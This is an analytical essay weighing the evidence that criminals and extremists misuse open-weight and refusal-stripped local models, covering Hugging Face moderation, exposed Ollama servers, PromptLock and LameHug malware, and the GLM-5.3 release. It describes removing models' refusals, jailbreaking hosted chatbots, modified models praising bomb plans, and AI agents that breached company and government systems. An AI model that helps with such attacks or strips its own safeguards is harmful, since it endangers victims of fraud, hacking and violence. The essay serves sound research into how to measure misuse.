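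These figures can't be compared to show a trend because each source counts something different. Only NPR's two figures describe the same kind of model at two dates, and they probably overstate the growth in distinct models, since one modified model uploaded by three people in five file sizes counts as 15 entries. The 6,500 modified models are also less than 1% of the language models on Hugging Face, which already listed about 700,000 in June 2024.

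Download figures can mislead even more. Lin and colleagues report that one model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had over 19 million downloads. It is an ordinary base model that the French company Mistral released without safety training. Developers routinely download such models as a starting point for their own, so most of those downloads probably had nothing to do with crime.

Many people also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. NPR reports that security researchers use such models to study attacks, and that police forces may use them to simulate terrorist plots. A crime novelist whose requests an ordinary model keeps refusing would probably want one too.

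### What hosting sites allow

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code, but it doesn't ban removing a model's refusals as such. Stokel-Walker points out that a model with its refusals removed may write malicious code on request even if its maker didn't design it for that.

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of rules dated April 2025, contains a stricter clause. Before uploading anything, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas, which tracks such policies, lists this as a duty of Australian users. Read literally, the clause would rule out most modified models, because a model that refuses nothing will also write terrorist propaganda.

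Enforcement seems to depend mainly on reports. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a repository, which opens a public discussion. Lin and colleagues write that the site acts only after such reports. Hugging Face can then remove the model or suspend the account.

Hugging Face's moderation of modified models looks inconsistent from outside. In early October 2026 it removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose maker had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same person's other modified models were still available in November, as was another uploader's version of GLM-5.3 whose description claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the others. Its policy matters more now that Nvidia has bought the site, because a much larger company is responsible for it.

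Experts disagree about what should be allowed. The developer of one popular program for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that doing so only turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves but thinks mass distribution creates its own risk. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the common removal method possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

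Woodward's distinction seems right. A skilled criminal loses very little when a site removes a model, but a fraudster who can only download a ready-made one might give up, and so might a teenager looking for instructions on self-harm.

Removing models from a site works badly when users expect it. In 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on image models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users then organized to copy the models to Hugging Face before they disappeared from Civitai. Language models spread in the same way. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list were already on at least one of five other platforms.

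Companies that sell access to models are a more effective barrier. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one "uncensored" model among 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one account. Most people who want a modified model therefore have to install it on their own computer or a rented server.

### Servers open to strangers

Someone who wants to use a local model without buying hardware can also use someone else's computer. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and the security company Censys, found 175,000 machines in 130 countries that were running Ollama, a popular program for local models, and could be reached from the open internet. The scanning lasted 293 days. A core of 23,000 machines, about 13% of the total, produced most of the activity.

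An exposed machine may answer anyone who finds its address. A spammer could have it write thousands of phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity, and an investigator who traced the emails' text to that machine would find an innocent person. Nearly half of the machines also let the model use tools to run code or contact other systems, for example, so a stranger might do far more with them than generate text.

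The study mostly documents the supply of machines that could be misused. The Reuters report on it, carried by Carrier Management (2026), describes "potentially illicit use cases" and what criminals could do with these machines. The researchers could read the standing instructions of only some of the models, and judged that about 7.5% of those could enable harm. This is weaker than evidence that someone was harmed.

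Later accounts can easily obscure this distinction. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the same study as an incident with "realized harms", although by the entry's own account the news report behind it describes no single incident. A researcher who counted the database's entries would therefore count an opportunity for misuse as actual misuse.

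Careful owners can avoid the problem by setting the program to accept connections only from their own machine, or by requiring a password.

### What criminals use

The best evidence on criminal services comes from Lin and colleagues, who searched seven directories of AI tools. They identified 188 web apps, 52 of which used models without safeguards. They also found 229 such apps on the code-sharing site GitHub and 32 listings on three underground forums. The services offered sexual role-play, unrestricted chat, help with hacking and malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On the forums, experienced members taught newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots others were selling.

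Paying customers are evidence that people use these services, but the use isn't always criminal. Lin and colleagues count sexual role-play and storytelling as malicious services. Much of that is legal in many countries, although they report that some of it involved children, which is a serious crime in many places. The figures also don't show how many people the hacking services' customers attacked.

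Most of these services aren't local for the customer either. An operator runs a downloaded model on a server and can keep records that the police may later seize. A fraudster who runs a model on their own laptop avoids that risk.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, reports that criminals download models without refusals and run them at home. It found that this is limited because the larger models that give better results need expensive hardware, and because many sellers of models built for crime are frauds. Talos researchers negotiated for access to one advertised service and eventually received a password that didn't work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency for a "crack" that would fix the login. Other would-be customers had lost money the same way.

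Talos concludes that these drawbacks lead many criminals to jailbreak ordinary hosted models instead. The argument about hardware has probably weakened since then. One of the group's examples was a version of Llama 2, from 2023, and the best models that fit on a laptop are now much better. Criminals can now use a free, downloadable model to write phishing emails in good French. For harder work, such as finding a new flaw in a bank's software, they would still want a much bigger model than a laptop can run.

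Talos also found that criminals, like other users, mostly want AI to help with programming, writing and research. It says AI makes familiar attacks more effective rather than creating new kinds. If that is right, most misuse of local models will look like ordinary crime carried out faster or with better-written text.

### Two malware cases

PromptLock and LameHug, both from 2025, are among the best-known examples of malware that uses an open-weight model, but neither is a case of criminals running a model on their own machines.

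In August 2025, the security company ESET announced PromptLock as the first known ransomware to use AI to write the scripts for each step of an attack. Ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, a model that an attacker could run privately, through Ollama. It had no victims, and researchers at New York University then recognized it as a prototype they had built for a study and uploaded to a malware-scanning site.

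In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that attackers had emailed malware called LameHug to government officials. It linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. Once on a victim's computer, LameHug used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the machine. But it accessed the model over the internet through Hugging Face's service rather than running it locally, so Hugging Face could have cut the attackers off, at least in principle.

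One reason for malware to contact a model on another computer is that a victim might notice a download of 10 GB or more, or a sudden slowdown. Attackers can avoid this by running the model on their own server. Investigators who find the malware would then see the server's address, but they might not learn which model it was running.

### Extremists and terrorists

The most frightening claim about extremists has little evidence to support it. The Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, told NPR that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive would destroy a particular U.S. building. This is reported use at most, because the person may have been boasting and "uncensored" could describe a website as easily as a model on a laptop. NPR's other examples are similar, including a member of a cybercrime forum who wanted an AI model for scam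 calls and was recommended a removal program.

There is much better evidence that violent people use AI in general. The CTC Sentinel article describes an incident tracker with more than 30 cases in which AI provided operational help with a real plot or attack. The cases involve at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. But these totals don't separate local from hosted models or show that attackers needed the AI's help, since some would have succeeded without it. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, has made AI part of combat and daily operations. That description would fit a hosted chatbot as well as a downloaded model.

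Skeptics think the danger is exaggerated. A May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel argues that many of the expected threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

*Guardrails Under Test* uses the first of these arguments to reach the opposite conclusion. A modified model on private hardware is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, and no company can see what its owner asks, so by the skeptics' own standards it should appeal to terrorists. This is a good argument that terrorists may switch to local models, but it is not evidence that they have. A free account with a hosted chatbot is even cheaper and easier to use, and falsely claiming to be a researcher may be enough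 to get many requests answered. The local model's main advantage is privacy, which matters most to people who already expect the police to be watching them.

The effect of modified models on isolated people may be a greater worry than bomb instructions. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research center in Nebraska, told NPR that some modified models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb. Such praise could encourage a lonely user for weeks, with nobody else in the conversation. This harm would be very hard to detect from outside, and even a seized laptop might not show whether the model had changed the user's mind.

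### Why neither silence nor downloads settle the matter

Providers find misuse of hosted models because they look for it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) opens with a hosted example, in which someone was revealed to have used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons. If that person had used a local model, there would have been no provider to notice.

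Suppose that criminals run 1,000 phishing campaigns with hosted models and another 1,000 with local ones. If providers detect 30% of the first group and investigators manage to link 1% of the second group to a local model, the public hears about 300 hosted cases and 10 local ones. Hosted models would then look 30 times as dangerous, although criminals used both equally. In general,

known cases = actual cases × share that someone detects and identifies

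and for local models nobody knows the last number. Ten known cases could mean ten actual cases or ten thousand.

Silence is therefore weak evidence, but how weak depends on the harm. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that a certain kind of local misuse is common or rare. The chance that it is common, after nobody has reported a case, is

P(common | silence) = P(silence | common) ÷ [P(silence | common) + P(silence | rare)]

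Suppose we start with a 50% chance that misuse is common. For quiet crimes such as phishing, the probability of hearing nothing might be 80% if misuse were common and 95% if it were rare. Hearing nothing then lowers the chance that misuse is common only slightly, to 0.80 ÷ 1.75, or 46%. For attacks that shut down hospitals across a whole country, the probability of hearing nothing might be 5% if they were common and 95% if they were rare. Hearing nothing then lowers the chance that they are common to 0.05 ÷ 1.00, or 5%. These probabilities are invented, but they show why a lack of reports is much stronger evidence against frequent disasters than against frequent fraud.

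Even when an attack causes a visible disaster, the tools used can remain unknown. If attackers took hospitals offline, everyone would know about the outage, but perhaps not whether the attackers had used a local model, a hosted one or none at all.

Download counts don't show what anyone asked a model to do, and they can overstate or understate how many people use it. Sokhansanj notes that Hugging Face publishes no per-user figures and hides the figures for some repositories. A person who rents a new cloud server every day may download the same model each time, which adds 30 to the count in a month. But one download can supply a criminal service that has thousands of customers, or a USB stick that a group passes around.

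The cases of misuse that become public are unlikely to be typical. They tend to involve people who boast in chat rooms, sell services openly or leave a server exposed, so the most careful offenders are probably missing. Prosecutions also come late, usually months or years after the misuse.

### Did GLM-5.3 cause visible harm?

The release of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, let people compare predictions with events. In early October 2026, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's own weights had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, the additional attacks would have sped up an existing trend, not created a new level of danger.

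Later that month, many critical software flaws came to light, including some in GitLab, a widely used service for storing and managing code. People began calling it "Black October". Companies that respond to break-ins were reportedly overstretched, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert still mostly stood by it, but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a period of expensive and difficult repairs. Lambert also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability rather than collapse.

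Some critics had objected that serious people never predicted a true disaster. Lambert answered with quotations from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that the model would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and Anthropic had warned that the fallout could be severe if such abilities spread. These quotations show that Lambert had not invented the view, although Anthropic's warning is hard to disprove because Anthropic described only what could happen.

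Nobody appears to have publicly traced the October flaws or the suspected Binance theft to a local model. The flaws would be poor evidence of misuse even if AI found most of them, because defenders who find a flaw first often disclose it. Anthropic's partners and Z.ai had already reported finding thousands of flaws with AI, so a sudden rise in disclosures could mean that defenders were doing well. The suspected Binance theft need not have involved AI, since thieves were stealing from cryptocurrency exchanges long before capable AI existed.

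The AI-related break-ins that investigators traced in 2026 involved hosted models, not local ones. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems. The comparison is unfair to hosted models in one respect, because AI companies have records of what their own agents did, which makes those attacks easier to trace. Still, it is a reason not to assume that an open-weight model was behind an unexplained attack.

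Lambert's first argument was also too strong. Five or six weeks without a disaster is decent evidence against the most extreme forecasts, which described harm that nobody could have missed. It is much weaker evidence against quieter attacks, because intruders can stay inside a network for months before anyone notices. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but as Lambert points out, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit such a site. Those further steps take time, so some of the harm from a release in late August might not have appeared by October.

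The dispute matters for policy because some people would wait for visible harm before acting. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that governments should act in advance only when the first warning would come too late. That test justifies early action against a takeover by superintelligent AI, but not against criminals hacking with open-weight models.

For hacking, governments could reasonably wait for the first serious attacks before restricting later releases, although copies of earlier models would stay in circulation. But this depends on knowing which attacks involved local models, and nobody reliably collects that information at present. The same reasoning doesn't apply to biology, where the first warning could be an epidemic.

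### What stronger evidence would look like

Police and security companies could learn a lot by recording a few more facts about each case, such as whether a seized laptop holds a language model, which one, whether someone had modified it, and what the saved conversations contain. They should also judge what the offender could have done without the model. A fraudster who had sent similar emails for ten years probably gained less from it than a beginner did. If incident trackers published these details, readers could at least tell local cases from hosted ones.

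Researchers could also set up decoy servers that look like exposed machines and record what strangers ask of them. This would add evidence of use to the count of 175,000 exposed machines. The decoys would miss everyone who runs a model at home, but they would show whether criminals look for free models on other people's computers and what they want from them.

Comparing attacks before and after a release is harder, because many things change at once. Suppose that attacks of a kind GLM-5.3 is good at rose from 100 to 160 a month after its release, while attacks of a kind it can't help with rose from 100 to 130. Attacks of the second kind rose by 30 without the model's help, so 30 of the extra 60 attacks of the first kind would probably have happened anyway. The other 30 might be due to the model. They could also be due to a new hosted model with the same strengths, so the comparison would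 be more convincing if the same pattern appeared after several releases.

People who disagree about the danger can also commit to falsifiable predictions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Casper, Juelich and two others, ends with nine about how the first major terrorist attack using AI may happen. The paper covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Casper told Pazzanese in the interview that an event counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The authors took these thresholds from laws on advanced AI.

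In the same interview, Casper said that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. This prediction is plausible but hard to prove wrong, because after an attack with a closed model almost everyone would call its safeguards poor. It also can't settle whether local models are the greater danger, since it would hold whether the model was open or closed. A more testable prediction might be that the attackers in the first such event will have had their own copy of the model's weights, which people who think the danger of open models is exaggerated could dispute.

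The thresholds suit rare catastrophes but exclude most ordinary crime. If local models helped fraudsters steal $10,000 from each of 20,000 people, the total would be $200 million, but no single theft would come close to meeting them. Someone who worries mainly about fraud needs a different prediction, such as one about the share of seized devices that contain a modified model.

A useful prediction also needs a rule for cases that nobody can resolve. The suspected Binance theft may have exceeded $1 billion, but it would not count as terrorism, and nobody has shown that the thieves used AI. Forecasters would have to agree beforehand on who judges such questions and how to score an attack if the number of victims is known but the perpetrators' computers are never found.
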